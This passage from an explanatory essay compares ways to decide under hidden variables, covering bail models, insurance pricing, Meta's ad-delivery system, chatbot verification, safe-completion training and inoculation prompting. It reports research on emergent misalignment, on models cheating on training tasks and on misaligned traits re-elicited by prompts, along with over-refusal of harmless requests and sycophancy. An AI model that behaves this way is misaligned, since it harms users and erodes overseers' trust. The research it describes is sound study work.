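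The effect on real decisions can be small. Yang and Dobbie applied the method to 264,379 cases of men released before trial in New York City between 2008 and 2013, of whom 76 percent were black. If the city had released only the half with the lowest predicted risk, black defendants would have made up 69.5 percent of those released if the model left race out and 70.4 percent if it averaged race out. The share of those released who missed a court date would have risen from 8.38 to 8.40 percent. Scaled up to the whole city, averaging out race would mean about 3,500 more black defendants released and 76 more missed appearances.

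The method also relies on the features being accurate. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) shows that an algorithm can discriminate when its inputs differ between black and white defendants who pose the same true risk. If police are quicker to arrest black people for the same behaviour, a criminal record overstates their risk, and averaging leaves the 54 points in place. Yang and Dobbie suggest estimating the weights from white defendants alone and applying them to everyone. This helps if the link between records and risk is more reliable for white people, but it doesn't correct the records of black defendants.

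### What averaging requires

An insurer needs to know the protected variable to train such a model, but many customers won't reveal their ethnicity. Lindholm and colleagues designed a neural network that needs this information for only some customers. The network takes the permitted features and produces one price for each possible value of the protected variable, and it learns to predict the variable where it is missing. On synthetic data, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network when every record was complete, and it did far better than an ordinary network trained only on complete records when much of the information was missing. The 2025 paper on privatised attributes adapts the approach to data that protect customers' privacy.

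There is more than one way to remove a variable's influence. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes a premium that is as insensitive as possible to the protected variable, and compares it with the averaged premium in a simulation where men are the riskier group. For most drivers, both premiums lie between the best estimates for women and men. But for drivers with the riskiest behaviour, the insensitive premium exceeds even the best estimate for men, so they pay more than their expected claims whatever their sex.

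An insurer that wants premiums to be unrelated to sex must charge some people more or less than their risk warrants. Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, analyse this trade-off for tariffs that sort customers into classes. Merging classes makes them reveal less about customers' sex, but beyond a certain point it always moves some premiums away from individual risk.

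For example, suppose that 80 women and 20 men each have an expected cost of €400, while 20 women and 80 men each have one of €600. If the insurer merges the two classes, everyone pays €500. On average, women then pay €60 more than their expected cost and men pay €60 less. The 80 low-risk women each pay €100 more than before, so a change meant to stop the tariff from distinguishing men and women costs most women money. Hansen and colleagues show how transfers between classes can correct such group averages, but when the classes already match individual risk, as they would here without the merger, any transfer moves premiums away from that risk.

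These designs face a legal obstacle because the developer has to use the protected variable in training. Yang and Dobbie knew of no tool in use in 2020 that followed their proposals, and they blame a rigid reading of the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Prince and Schwarcz list requiring such models as a possible reform. A company that adopted one voluntarily in 2026 would have a better defence than a company with a parity target, because it would be using race to remove the influence of race, not to reach a particular racial result. It would still have to explain why it collected data on race.

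### Steering results with estimates of the group

Some organisations must meet a target for results without knowing who belongs to which group. Meta, the owner of Facebook, took on such a target for housing adverts. An advertiser chooses an eligible audience, and Meta's algorithm selects who in it sees the advert. If the algorithm predicts that men will click more often, it may show the advert mostly to men, even though the advertiser wanted to reach everyone.

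In June 2022 Meta settled a Fair Housing Act case with the Justice Department. It paid a $115,054 penalty, the maximum under the Act, and agreed not to offer housing advertisers targeting options that describe or relate to protected characteristics. IoT World Today's *Meta Unveils New Ad Algorithms to Settle DOJ Lawsuit* reports that Meta also gave up a tool for reaching people who resembled an advertiser's chosen audience. Finally, Meta had to build what it called the Variance Reduction System.

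While an advert is running, this system estimates the make-up of the audience so far, compares it with the eligible audience and adjusts later delivery to narrow the difference. Meta measures the difference, or variance, as the share of views that would have to move from one group to another for the two audiences to match. If women make up 50 percent of the eligible audience and 38 percent of the views, the variance for sex is 12 percent.

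Meta proposed the consultancy Guidehouse as the independent reviewer, and the Justice Department agreed. Guidehouse reported that in one four-month period, about 81 percent of housing adverts met the looser standard, a variance of at most 10 percent for estimated race and ethnicity, and about 59 percent met the stricter standard of at most 5 percent. Guidehouse calculated the variance itself instead of relying on Meta's figures.

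The measure behind these figures counts views rather than people, so showing an advert ten times to one woman counts as much as showing it once to each of ten women. Meta could also lower the variance by showing adverts to fewer people. If 300 men and 200 women see an advert meant equally for both, the variance is 10 percent. Cutting the men's views to 200 would bring the variance to zero, but no more women would see the advert. Steering can also raise costs for advertisers, who may have to pay more to reach people the algorithm would not have chosen.

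The estimates of race come from surnames and neighbourhoods, and the measured variance depends on how Meta uses them. Suppose that 1,000 eligible people live in an area where 60 percent of residents are black, and 1,000 in an area where 20 percent are. An advert gets 500 views in the first area and 300 in the second, one per person. If black and other residents of each area see it equally often, 360 of the 800 viewers are black. That is 45 percent, compared with 40 percent of the eligible audience, so the true variance is 5 percentage points. A method that assigns everyone to the most likely group would count everyone in the first area as black and nobody in the second. Black people would then appear to make up 62.5 percent of viewers and 50 percent of the eligible audience, a variance of 12.5 percentage points.

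Keeping the probabilities, 0.6 and 0.2, gives the right answer here. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*. For a parity target, an estimate only has to get the group's share right among the people each candidate rule would select, which is usually much easier than guessing each individual's group correctly. But someone with access to true group membership has to train the estimate, and it must cover the rules the decision maker will actually use. If Meta's algorithm favoured white residents within the first area, estimates based on neighbourhood alone would not show it.

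Steering with estimates also doesn't stop a system from using proxies. A delivery algorithm that doesn't know people's race can change the racial make-up of an audience only through features that correlate with race. The variance doesn't measure whether the right people within each group saw the advert. This may matter less for a housing advert than for a job, because no applicant loses a place they had earned.

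Meta has since voluntarily extended the system to job adverts. The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that Meta would remain under court oversight and regular review until 27 June 2026. Once those reviews end, outsiders have much less evidence about whether the system still works.

### Verifying who is asking

A chatbot developer can't estimate intent from a surname, but it can ask users to verify their identity and refuse verified users less often, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Verification helps by splitting users into two groups with different shares of malicious people.

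In the earlier example, refusing all 1,000 users was better than answering them all, because the 20 malicious users could each do 100 units of harm, while answering each legitimate user did one unit of good. Now suppose that 600 of the legitimate users verify themselves and one attacker gets through with false credentials. Answering these 601 people does 600 units of good and 100 units of harm, so the developer can answer them and continue to refuse the rest.

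A credential is a better proxy for intent than the wording of a request, which an attacker can easily copy, but it is still a proxy. The more harm an answer could do, the more reliable the check has to be. In this example, answering verified users is worthwhile if fewer than about one in 100 is malicious. If an answer could do 1,000 times as much harm as good, as may be true in parts of biology, the limit is about one in 1,000, so even one attacker among 601 verified users is too many.

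The 380 legitimate users who don't verify may be worse off. Attackers now make up 4.8 percent of the unverified group, compared with 2 percent of all users before, so the developer has reason to be stricter with anyone who lacks a credential. Students, hobbyists and independent researchers could find credentials hardest to get. They would be in the same position as the invented firm's well-qualified women who had never sung in a choir.

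Verification also reduces privacy, because it links a named person to sensitive questions. A security researcher's prompts might describe an unpatched flaw in an employer's network, and a biologist's might reveal unpublished work. A third party could confirm that someone is a qualified professional without telling the developer their name, but the developer would then find it harder to investigate misuse.

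Access also has to be in place before people need it. A check that took several days would not have helped Hugging Face's staff during the intrusion. A credential helps only if every filter between the user and the model takes it into account.

### Judging the answer instead of the asker

A developer that can't learn a user's intent can choose a target that doesn't depend on intent. OpenAI did this for GPT-5 with a method it calls safe completions. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem by asking OpenAI's earlier model, o3, twice for the same technical details about setting off a small firework charge from a distance. The model gave full instructions when the request sounded like an engineering exercise, but refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious.

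Safe-completion training begins with supervised examples of three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each reply with

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The safety score measures how well the reply complies with OpenAI's content policy, with larger deductions for more serious violations. The helpfulness score is high if the reply does what the user asked or offers useful alternatives. The invented scores below show how the formula ranks four replies to a risky request.

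| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| answer with some borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| general explanation and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Giving everyone a partial answer can be better than refusing everyone or answering everyone in full. In the example with 1,000 users, suppose a general explanation gives legitimate users half the benefit of a full answer and lets each attacker do 5 units of harm instead of 100. The explanation then does 490 units of good and 100 of harm. Refusing everyone does no good or harm, and answering everyone in full does more harm than good.

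Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. Human reviewers, who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy, judged replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Human judgement | Refusal training | Safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reply is safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| reply is the more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

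A model also graded replies to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. Where the user's intent was unclear, GPT-5 Thinking's safety score was 9 percentage points above o3's. Its failures were also milder; on prompts related to biological risk, 14.7 percent of its unsafe replies could have caused moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled pair gives better evidence about the method. On the biology prompts, the models in that pair were equally safe, but the one trained with safe completions was more helpful by about half a point on a four-point scale.

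Part of the gain in helpfulness comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice the next lowest. In the controlled test, helpfulness rose most for malicious prompts, by more than a full point, mostly through better refusals. The gains were significant but small for harmless and ambiguous prompts, which matter most for over-refusal.

The method still takes some account of intent. If a user openly states a harmful purpose, the model should refuse even general information that the policy would otherwise allow, so a malicious user still does better by not stating it. Legitimate experts also get less help. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5 the firework request, it withheld the figures a licensed professional would need and suggested asking the manufacturer. Over-refusal also persists at OpenAI despite the method, as GPT-5.5's refusals of harmless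 protein research show, though a separate filter may have caused some of them.

Later work tries to get similar replies without retraining. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) edit the activations of small open models during generation. If the activations point towards refusal, the method pushes the reply towards refusing at the start, then gradually towards explaining the risk and offering an alternative. The researchers report more constructive replies to harmful requests, with little loss on ordinary tasks. But the check detects the model's own tendency to refuse, so if a harmless phrase has become a refusal trigger, the user may get a more polite refusal instead of an answer. Matched harmless examples address that mistake more directly.

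When training questions have known answers, a developer can also address sycophancy by rewarding the model for ending up with the right answer, regardless of whether it gave way to the user. SMART partly does this. The approach is harder to use when nobody knows the right answer, as with advice about a business plan.

### Naming the unwanted trait during training

Inoculation prompting is related to proxies only by analogy. It is meant for training data that teach a model something useful together with something unwanted. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) train the model with an added instruction to show the unwanted trait, then remove the instruction when the model is in use.

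In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally a model learns both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

The researchers also tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, starts to behave harmfully in general. They added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three training sets that cause emergent misalignment. The models still learned the narrow task but showed almost no general misbehaviour. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention the flaw in the code did not have this effect.

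Tan, Woodruff and colleagues think the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. If the prompt explains why the answers are in Spanish, there is less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere. Averaging works similarly. When Yang and Dobbie included race in training, it accounted for part of the risk that the model would otherwise have attributed to a criminal record. In both cases, the developer supplies an explanation during training so that the model doesn't attribute the effect to something else, then removes that explanation afterwards.

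The analogy is loose, though, because an inoculation prompt doesn't reveal a hidden variable and these experiments have no outcome target. They also don't show that the method would stop a model from penalising harmless words or users who say "I think". A researcher could test this by adding an instruction such as "Refuse anything that sounds dangerous" to refusal training, removing it afterwards and counting refusals of both harmless and harmful requests. The model might lose justified caution as well as unjustified caution.

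*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) also shows that the method hides a trait more than it removes it. The researchers trained small Qwen models on harmful advice with the "evil assistant" instruction. The 7-billion-parameter models then gave misaligned answers 1.2 percent of the time without a system prompt and 48.1 percent of the time when the instruction was restored. Less direct prompts, such as one about risky advice, also brought the behaviour back.

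A prompt's wording is an imperfect guide to whether it will elicit misaligned answers. Across the prompts tested on the 7-billion-parameter models, the rate of misaligned answers had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how closely the model's activations resembled those from training, and 0.67 with similarity in the text. A developer could therefore check activations to find dangerous prompts, but only among prompts that somebody has thought to try.

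Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, cite evidence that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in production training, where models had become misaligned by learning to cheat on their tasks. They also list several weaknesses, including that the method needs a model that can already show the unwanted trait when asked, and that it can suppress wanted traits too. Their alternative replaces the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to produce the unwanted trait. The developer attaches the adapter during training and discards it afterwards.

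In nine experiments, the simplest version of the adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits and left fewer prompts that could bring them back, but it retained less of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting did. The results were too uncertain to establish how much better the adapters are overall. In one experiment on a model that followed instructions poorly, the adapters were among the most effective methods against sycophancy. But the sycophancy test used incorrect user opinions, so it doesn't show whether the model would still accept a correct one.

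### Choosing a design

The choice of design depends on who knows the hidden variable, what the law allows and whether a target based on something observable would serve the same purpose.

| Situation | Suitable design | Who may still lose out |
|---|---|---|
| The decision maker knows the variable and may use it | group-specific thresholds | people near the cutoff in the group with the higher one |
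| The variable may be used in training but not in decisions, and results need not be equal | averaging over it | groups whose permitted features look worse |
| Only estimates are available, and results must be similar | steering with estimates | people who lack the features typical of their group |
| Only the user can reveal the variable | verification | legitimate users without credentials |
| The harm depends mainly on what the answer contains | judging the answer | experts who need the missing detail |

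It makes sense to consider the target first, because a target based on something observable removes much of the need to guess. A developer can then combine designs. In the example with 1,000 users, giving everyone a general explanation produces a net benefit of 390 units, and giving full answers only to verified users produces 500. Giving verified users full answers and everyone else the general explanation produces 595.

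If a firm must hire women and men at equal rates without considering sex, averaging won't achieve this, and asking applicants to verify their sex won't help because the firm may not use the answer. The firm can look for a selection test on which women and men do equally well, or recruit more women who are qualified. If it can do neither, it has to relax the target, get permission to use sex, or accept that some well-qualified women will lose their places to less qualified ones.
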